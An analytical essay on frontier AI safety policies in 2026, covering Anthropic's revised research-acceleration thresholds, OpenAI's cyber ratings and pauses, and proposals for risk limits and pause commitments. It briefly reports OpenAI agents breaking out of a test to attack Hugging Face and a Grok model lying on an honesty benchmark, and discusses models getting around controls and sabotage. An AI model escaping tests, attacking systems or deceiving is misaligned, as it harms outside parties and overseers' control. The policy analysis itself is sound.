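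Anthropic has since become more definite about its newer models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. That doesn't prove Opus 4 could do so fifteen months earlier, but it suggests Anthropic had its protections running before it needed them. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons.

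#### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI made a similar decision when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity, its first launch at that level. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but said it could not rule this out.

Under OpenAI's policy, a High rating in cybersecurity also calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but OpenAI did not apply them to GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own policy and therefore California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the requirement only for models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without direction. It judged from indirect tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked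 this autonomy, and it denied breaking the law.

OpenAI's reading fits its stated reason for the safeguards, that a capable model acting alone for long periods might get around its controls. But the company applied two standards of proof to the same model. It rated the model High on cyber ability because it could not rule that level out, yet it went ahead without the safeguards when it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The same kind of doubt about autonomy should arguably have been enough to require the safeguards.

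#### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Doubt matters much more at this level because a Critical rating can halt development. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. On 18 August, it still called its evidence preliminary. On 1 September, it designated the model Critical in *Path to Astra*.

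Over those 25 days, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold to treating it as having done so. Starting with precautions made sense, since the company had already left one model unmonitored because it underestimated its capabilities. If OpenAI had waited for the final designation before tightening controls, staff would have spent most of August working with a possibly Critical model under ordinary controls.

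### Claude Opus 4.6 and the limits of testing

By contrast, Anthropic determined on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they no longer helped to rule the threshold out. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff members thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

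Anthropic surveyed sixteen of its staff. Because they had used the model in their own work, they could pick up weaknesses that a short test misses. But the sample was small, and all of them were judging their own employer's model. Anthropic called such assessments "more subjective than we would like".

If Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from a misaligned model and explain how it had reduced them. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its finding that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore did much of the work that a crossing would have required, so a mistaken finding would have mattered less.

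Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold. Since March 2025, Anthropic had had one threshold for automating entry-level research and another for dramatically accelerating progress. The new research threshold kept only the more demanding idea, and version 3.0 added a separate threshold for the risk of sabotage.

### Rewording the automated research threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at the point where a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling the rate at which AI improves. Others thought it could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to reach because doubling research effort may not double progress.

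Those readings can differ greatly. When METR later asked Anthropic staff how much AI helped them, those using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated the speed-up in the models' benchmark scores at only 1.9 times. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without AI, but even a large error would leave it far above the measured speed-up.

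In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) made clear that the company meant the rate of progress. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if it observed or expected progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Automation also had to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend had to be capable of producing further acceleration if it continued. Version 3.1 added that models could also meet the threshold by replacing all the company's research staff at a competitive cost.

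Anthropic called the revision in version 3.1 of its safety policy a clarification, but it also changed what staff had to judge. Under version 3.0 they judged a model's ability, whereas they now had to judge the pace of progress across the whole company, including progress that it only expected.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, added a requirement that progress also be twice as fast as it was in the fastest period of at least three model generations that Anthropic has observed without significant AI contributions. Continuing the trend must now be "likely" to bring greater acceleration, whereas before it was enough that it "could".

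The second comparison can change the result. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is ninefold a year, so double the rate is 81-fold.

Now suppose progress has been ninefold a year for several generations without much help from AI. The easy improvements then run out, and people working alone would manage only threefold a year, but with AI's help the company still achieves ninefold. At the threefold rate, that would take two years (3 × 3), so AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened without it, even though the pace is no faster than before.

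| Version | Comparison | Does the ninefold year meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | No, if progress was ninefold a year in that period |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Double the rate expected without AI | Yes: 9 = 3 × 3 |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Double that rate, and double the fastest extended rate without AI | No: the second comparison needs 81 |

Anthropic said it wants the threshold to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the creation of better AI systems. If the pace of progress stays constant because AI help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, there may be good reason to expect that pace to continue. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

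The new wording suits that purpose, but the research threshold no longer covers the danger of relying on AI systems that could make mistakes in the research or interfere with it. Staff would already rely heavily on such systems in the ninefold year, when AI supplies half of the company's progress, measured in doublings of effective compute. Anthropic therefore has to address that danger through its misalignment threshold.

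### A close call in the summer of 2026

The August Risk Report was the first to apply the new wording. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but said that an overall speed-up above two seemed "plausible".

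METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

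The dispute was about whether Anthropic had ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold, as well as about rounding 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" suggests that it had, but in the private wording the company considered a crossing unlikely and could not rule it out. Anthropic's policy doesn't require the same response to the second finding as its 2024 rules would have, but readers of the public report still needed to know which finding the company had made.

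METR also spent about 11 weeks studying how fast AI research was accelerating at Anthropic. It estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In Anthropic's example, where the normal yearly gain is ninefold, 1.9 times the normal rate would be a 65-fold yearly gain. The interval would run from 27-fold to about 470-fold, which includes values far below and far above the 81-fold threshold. These conversions are only illustrative, because the scores come from a benchmark index and not from effective compute.

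The thezvi post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with the first Mythos model and no lasting change in the trend. Including unreleased internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend. Outsiders who rely on released models will therefore tend to notice an acceleration late.

On the rest of the threshold, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI as of October and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop it continuing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, said it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

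A literal reading of version 3.4 gives some support to the opposite view. If AI accounts for two-thirds of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the rate would have risen to 1.3 without it. Progress would then be nearly twice as fast as in the past, but only about 1.5 times as fast as it would have been without AI. The choice of baseline could lower the figure further. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025. If that faster period lasted for three model generations, it would raise the past rate against which a doubling is measured.

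METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Outsiders can do little to settle the dispute about the facts, although they can follow the one about wording.

### Met by expectation

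Anthropic changed its position quickly in the autumn, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. By 10 November, it had decided that the threshold was met.

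The day before, Anthropic had said in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the system card covers one model, while the filing is based on the company's overall pace and expectations, which have counted towards the threshold since version 3.1.

The blogger thezvi was unconvinced by the system card. He pointed out that METR's estimate of 1.9 was for an internal system called Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 was a variant of the slightly older Model 3. He thought the two were close enough in ability that Anthropic could not confidently deny that Mythos 5.2 was accelerating its research as much as the threshold describes. His objection shows a weakness in judging this threshold one model at a time. If each new model speeds up research only slightly, a company could clear every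 model and still find that its research had doubled in speed.

Benchmarks show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that caused it, and Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". A company that waited for the benchmarks would be warned after the danger had begun, so it helps to act on expected progress.

But a forecast is much harder to check than a test result. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when it expected it. Its forecasts of how those models would perform were among the material METR could not share. Anthropic made the more cautious finding at a time when admitting to a danger might have put off investors, but readers cannot tell how strong its evidence was.

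The finding's effect on the rest of the policy is also unclear. The company must obtain an external review of a significantly redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If only future models justify the finding, the company could argue that none of its current models has crossed the threshold. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

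On 5 November, McCandlish promised to publish Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its policy. A week later, Zinner could find no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's website. Version 3.4 still appears to be the latest version of the policy, but according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic is considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

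## Judging whether fixed thresholds are enough

Anthropic defined its automated research threshold in three ways between February and July 2026, and outsiders still could not tell from the published evidence whether its models had crossed the threshold. Some leading experts on these policies think the problem starts with naming a level of ability in advance and attaching consequences to it, though better wording might have helped.

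Critics of frontier AI safety policies disagree about what is wrong with them. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, thinks the old thresholds committed the company to safeguards it could not reasonably deliver. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies risk management at AI companies, want firmer numbers behind the thresholds and complain that companies have been making theirs vaguer. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking its policy over GPT-5.3-Codex, objects mainly to companies writing their own rules and judging their own compliance.

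### Capability as a stand-in for risk

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but the danger also depends on who can use it, what they try to do and how well the safeguards work. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study of twelve companies' policies, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that better software tools or new methods of attack can require stronger safeguards even if the model stays the same.

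In the earlier worked example, twenty people attempt an attack each year, and safeguards that deny the model's help to 19 of them hold the yearly chance of a success to about 3.8%. If jailbreaks then spread and six of the twenty get help, the chance rises to about 13%, far above the company's 5% limit. The model's capabilities have not changed since its release, so a rule based only on capabilities gives the company no reason to act. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many policies do not explicitly connect capabilities with their potential real-world effects.

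The usual defence of capability thresholds is that companies can test ability but mostly have to guess at risk. SaferAI's own researchers offer another in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). They observe that developers had few safeguards against the gravest harms, so capability was the main thing they could vary. Where that is true, capability tracks risk fairly well. It is less true of biological weapons, because companies now have classifiers, and whether a release is dangerous or tolerable depends largely on how strong those classifiers are. Safeguards against misaligned models are far less developed, so capability is still a reasonable measure of that risk.

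Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea for these policies in 2023, now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous models. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, he wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. He calls this situation, in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high, a "grey zone", and expects it to last a long time. A company can use a threshold to tell when it has entered the zone, but the threshold gives it little evidence to persuade a government or a rival that the danger is real.

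### What the old thresholds did inside Anthropic

Karnofsky advised Anthropic on its policy and joined full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on it. He spent about a year pushing for the rewrite, so he is hardly neutral, but he credits the old version with achievements.

The clearest effect of Anthropic's policy was resistance to jailbreaks. Its researchers prioritized classifiers to block them largely because of the policy, and much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into live products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose legitimate requests had been blocked, and decided who should be exempt. Partners that offer Claude on other platforms had to run the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities or their own views about what was dangerous, and a published commitment helped settle arguments. Karnofsky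 believes Anthropic would not have achieved this robustness without something very like the policy, though he is unsure the goal deserved so much effort.

He also found it useful that Anthropic wrote a public report on its ASL-3 safeguards. When staff later proposed changing the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

The results on security were mixed. Anthropic hired and built more, but concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems, which make model weights harder to steal. Karnofsky worries that this drew effort away from duller improvements that would have protected against a wider range of threats. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which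 Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.

Karnofsky thought the requirements for the level after ASL-3 did more harm than good. Staff generally understood them to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same. The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. The company could either bet on projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope it would not have to meet the standard soon.

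If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have had to slow down while its rivals carried on. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

Gallagher draws the opposite lesson from the same testimony in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 Midas Project article. Gallagher argues that one should expect such pressure when a company judges its own compliance, and that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers behind billion-dollar training runs would not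 tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

Events since the rewrite partly support each side. METR judged that the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report understated how much the company's research was accelerating, even though most of the burdensome consequences of admitting it had already been removed. A company can have reasons to play down a danger even when admitting it would not require a pause. But in its stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that the automated research threshold had been met. That admission would have had far more serious consequences for the company under the old rules, so its candour is what one would expect if Karnofsky's argument is right.

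### Controls written years ahead

According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, language models were essentially chat interfaces when Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023. They can now browse the web, run code and act on a computer without supervision at every step, so a list of controls from 2023 could easily protect against the wrong things.

Anthropic replaced such a list in its ASL-3 security standard. The first version named measures such as central storage of sensitive weights, cryptographic signatures on software and sweeps of the company's premises for intruders. Version 2.0 relied less on specific measures and instead named the attackers the company had to withstand, including criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and its own employees. It excluded states that targeted the company specifically and about ten non-state groups of comparable skill.

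The second version defines the goal more exactly but leaves the means more open. That is arguably better for security, since a company can complete a checklist and still leave an obvious gap, but it is harder to check. An auditor can establish whether a company stores its weights centrally much more easily than whether a criminal gang would fail to steal them. Anthropic did include one figure, an expectation that 5–10% of its employees would work on security or related tasks. Five months earlier it had put that share at around 8%, so meeting the expectation required nothing new.

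Anthropic never finished specifying the higher levels. In 2023 it promised that, before training ASL-3 models, it would define the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and tests that would give early warning of them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped this promise without flagging the change in its main version history, although it did discuss the change in a marked-up comparison linked from the same page. Anthropic replied that its policy contained thresholds for ASL-4, which was true, but the policy lacked the detailed warning tests. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards either.

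Campos and colleagues, by contrast, think companies can do most of the preparation before the final training run. Staff can work out how an attack might unfold, decide how much risk to accept, choose what to measure and forecast which safeguards they will need. Only the measurements and an open-ended search for unforeseen dangers have to wait for the model. This leaves less to do just before a launch, when delays are most disruptive.

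Anthropic's experience suggests that each side is right about a different level. An early target produced protections at ASL-3 that might not otherwise exist, but setting one early for ASL-4 did little to speed up the work because nobody could see how to reach it.

### Models that never leave the company

Many safeguards take effect before public release, but a model can cause harm earlier. Staff may rely on it for sensitive work, someone may steal it, or it may break out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's Risk Reports partly because they cover some models that only staff can use.

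This objection is more about when a rule applies than about thresholds themselves. OpenAI's Critical level and its monitoring rule for models at least as capable as Sol both apply before release. Testing a model during training is harder in practice because the model keeps changing and, without a release date, staff have no deadline for finishing their tests.

It can be unclear whether a public release requires new tests, and a capability threshold is of little use if a company can treat a much stronger system as one it has already tested. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, the company first said that Deep Think ran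 on Gemini 3 Pro and was therefore covered by that model's evaluations, then said that it had done additional safety evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

### Measurable tests and vaguer ones

xAI's apparent breach of its own limit is one of the better arguments for fixed thresholds. In August 2025, the company, which makes the Grok models, adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK honesty benchmark. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that carries out tasks on its own.

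The numerical limit did not stop xAI, but anyone who compared two published figures could see the problem. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards, people instead argued about what the policy's wording meant, and no independent body existed to settle the dispute. But a precise test also has a weakness, because a company can improve its score without making the model more honest. The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit, which may reflect either greater honesty or xAI's work on the score itself.

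SaferAI made a similar complaint about Anthropic's 2024 rewrite of its policy. The first version set one ASL-3 threshold at a 50% success rate on tasks related to autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and spread without human help. Version 2.0 instead required Anthropic to judge whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI objected that the company had replaced a measurable commitment with a request to trust its judgement. He had expected the policy to become more specific as Anthropic's risk management matured.

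Anthropic's old numerical threshold was less fixed than it looked. Anthropic listed five tasks, each of which would take an expert roughly two to eight hours, but described them as examples and placeholders that it would almost certainly change. It also had to decide what counted as success, and in one evaluation it gave the model credit for a task if the model succeeded once in ten attempts.

Still, Anthropic's later finding on Claude Opus 4.6 supports Papadatos's point, because it rested mainly on a staff survey. But the model had done so well on the automated tests that a fixed pass mark might have placed it above the threshold even if it could not do the job. Measurable tests make a company's conduct easier to check, but they can trigger safeguards too early or measure the wrong thing.

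Stelling and colleagues found loose wording in most of the twelve policies. Companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". They often left it unclear who could veto a decision. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

### Proposed repairs

#### Explicit risk thresholds

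Campos and colleagues want each policy to start from an explicit risk threshold, which they call a risk tolerance. If severity is hard to quantify, a company can put a probability on a described scenario instead. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The US aviation regulator sets a much stricter limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

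A stated limit addresses the complaint that capability is only a proxy, because the company has to say what level of harm its thresholds are meant to prevent. It also makes a weakened commitment easier to notice. If a company raises its limit from 5% to 10%, everyone can see that it has become more permissive, but a change in what it means by "acceptable" may go unnoticed.

But AI has nothing like aviation's long record of flights from which to estimate the probability. An explicit limit also doesn't solve the incentive problem and may worsen it, since a company under pressure can adjust a contested estimate more easily than a test score.

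Even if each company stays within its own risk limit, the total risk can also be large. If twelve companies each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. To keep the total below 5%, each company would have to stay below about 0.43%. This is a good reason for regulators to set the limit, as Campos and colleagues would prefer.

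#### Paired indicators of risk and control

Two proposed kinds of measurement would make the risk limit usable. A Key Risk Indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's performance on a particular task. A Key Control Indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching one. Once a company has fixed its risk limit and knows how capable the model is, it can work out how strong the safeguards have to be.

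With the figures from the worked example (twenty attackers, a 0.1% chance of success unaided and a limit of 5% a year), the pairs are:

| Each attacker's chance of success with the model's help | Attackers to whom safeguards must deny that help |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | None |
| 1% | 17 of 20 |
| 2% | 19 of 20 |
| 5% | All 20 |

If jailbreaks spread and the safeguards stop only 14 attackers, the control indicator shows the problem even though the model has not changed. The company probably should not release the model in the last row, because it is unlikely to find a safeguard that never fails.

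The pairs are only as reliable as the estimates that connect them. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts on, for instance, which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of infecting a large company by ten percentage points. The experts could be badly wrong. Control indicators are also hard to find for misaligned models. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies' plans were weakest in this area, and that OpenAI's indicators looked more like goals for a model's behaviour than measurable levels. If the company takes both measurements itself, it also still has a reason to report good news.

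#### Regular reassessment

Repeated testing addresses outdated controls and changes after release. If it is scheduled independently of releases, it can also catch dangers from internal models. Microsoft, for example, promises to re-evaluate models at least every six months to account for better tools and further training. Naver, a South Korean developer, calls for re-evaluation every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance.

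Assessments scheduled only by calendar may be too far apart if effective compute grows quickly. Effective compute triples in six months if it grows ninefold a year, but increases ninefold in that time if it grows 81-fold a year. Anthropic's 2024 policy addressed this by also calling for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which would take less than four months at the faster rate.

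Reassessment also gives a company more occasions to loosen its rules. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from weakening. Karnofsky thinks people should judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against change. To do that, outsiders need to be able to find the change and understand the reason for it. Obsolete's account of the ASL-4 promise suggests this was not always easy.

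#### Requiring an argument for safety

The remaining proposal is to drop the fixed list of safeguards and require a company to argue, with evidence, that the risk is low. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry. Karnofsky compares it to the system used by the FDA, the US drug regulator, where a company has some freedom in how it makes its case but must address certain topics.

This answers the objection about outdated lists better than the other repairs do, because a developer can use a safeguard that nobody had thought of when the policy was written. It can cover internal models if the company must make its argument before staff start using them. But a breach would be harder to spot than xAI's was, since two careful readers may disagree about whether an argument is strong enough.

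The comparison with drugs also depends on a regulator that can refuse approval. Under a voluntary policy, the company both makes the argument and decides whether to accept it. Gallagher prefers the model of financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under a regulator's oversight and auditors check companies against them. The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that policymakers can define good standards for a technology that changes this fast. Gallagher largely agrees about technical standards, but sees this as a reason to have independent specialists write them.

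## Deciding what to do when safeguards are not ready

A company whose model is too dangerous for its current safeguards can stop work on it, delay until the safeguards are ready, restrict who uses it, or go ahead and explain why. Companies differ mainly in which of these they promise by default and how they can get out of it.

Restricting access works best against misuse, because a developer can keep a model from unvetted users while vetted customers keep using it. It helps much less with a model that the developer's own staff cannot control. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face, so limits on customers could not have prevented the breach.

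Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic can also proceed on the grounds that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. If it thinks the absolute risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on this argument, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of proceeding and list what the company has done to alert the public and press for regulation. These requirements make the choice visible, but Anthropic can meet all of them and still release the model.

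### The pause promise and its exceptions

Until February 2026, Anthropic's default was to delay until adequate protections were in place, and it dealt with competitors through an exception.

In the first version of the policy, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote the policy's example, in which a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. The second version broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. A competitor could therefore trigger the exception without any bad intent.

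OpenAI's clause, which dates from April 2025, is similar but has more conditions. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed and announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The trigger is also narrower, because the rival must already have released the system. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

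Anthropic replaced its promise and exception with three conditional commitments, which are in Appendix A of version 3.4. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
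| There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall efforts to reduce risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, as needed, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

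These commitments leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and one rival has poor safeguards. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. But a catastrophe seems most likely in this kind of race. A model that could help people make weapons, but could not automate research, would not trigger a duty to delay either.

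Anthropic calls the commitments "necessarily high-level and limited". Since April 2026, the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in other situations, and the company now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This wording leaves the decision to the company's leaders at the time.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic has little evidence about its rivals. On paper, the old policy kept the strong safeguards in place in that case, while the new one doesn't require Anthropic to add them.

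### Testing the collective action argument

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a careful company can make the world less safe if it stops while others continue. A hypothetical example shows what would have to happen for this to be true.

Suppose a developer called Alder has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a less careful one called Birch has a 4% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.98 × 0.96), or 5.92%. If Alder stops and Birch's risk stays the same, the total falls to 4%. Alder's decision makes the world less safe only if it raises Birch's risk above 5.92%, almost 1.5 times its original level.

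Birch's risk could plausibly rise if it won Alder's customers and used the revenue to grow faster, or if it lost the benefit of Alder's safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes another way a careful company affects its rivals. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If Alder has this kind of influence and gives it up, Birch may become less careful.

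But Birch's risk might also fall, because it would have less reason to hurry without a close rival, and a pause by Alder might alarm governments into acting. Amodei concedes that a leading safety-minded company also accelerates the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's approach pushes competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distil from (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. If Birch depended on Alder in this way and its risk fell to 3%, the total would also fall to 3%.

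The argument also depends on which company makes it. If Birch were the one considering stopping, Alder's risk would have to almost triple, from 2% to more than 5.92%, for Birch's decision to increase the total risk. The argument is strongest for the company that adds the least risk, and most developers can probably persuade themselves that they are that company. It also gets stronger as the risk from other developers rises. If the others posed a combined risk of 20%, Alder would bring the total to 21.6%, and a rise of 1.6 percentage points in the others' risk would cancel out the benefit of Alder stopping.

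Alder could also delay for a few weeks to halve its own risk to 1%. The total would then fall to 4.96%, and the delay would be worthwhile unless it pushed Birch's risk above about 4.97%. This leaves less room for Birch's risk to rise than stopping altogether would, but Birch would also have much less time to pull ahead. An argument against stopping for good may therefore not apply to a short delay.

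If both companies conclude that stopping alone is pointless, the total stays at 5.92%, even if each would have stopped had the other agreed to. This makes it a collective action problem. Anthropic has not estimated how its rivals would respond to a pause, and it acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

### For and against dropping the promise

Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real, but their first reaction to Anthropic's change was rather negative. They worried mainly that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged the company's reputation and possibly prompted regulators to step in. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning, because pausing would have hurt Anthropic itself. They doubt that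 people would react the same way to a Risk Report in which Anthropic judged the risk unacceptably high but still defended the release.

Williams and Freund also worried about the example Anthropic was setting. Many people had thought the pause promise was binding, and the company had not corrected them, which they argued gave the public less reason to trust its new commitments. Other developers might weaken their own promises without adding anything like Risk Reports. Williams and Freund also argued that if Anthropic believed only collective action would work, it should push harder for regulation. In the meantime, it could have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as requiring board approval to release models above a certain capability level.

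Williams and Freund came to support the change mainly by considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, but it would then have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. It could have left the promise in place and used the exception, but it would then have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. Williams and Freund preferred the last option because they thought it better to be honest than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing protection, and they welcomed its commitment to match better safeguards elsewhere.

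Their reasoning depends partly on their prediction that Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They may have been right about a pause lasting years, but within months both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work for weeks at a time.

### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI's first pause was a response to the Hugging Face breach in July and did not involve a capability threshold. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. In its August account, OpenAI said it fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided workload by workload what else could resume.

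The clearest case of a threshold slowing development came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, starting with those for safety and alignment research.

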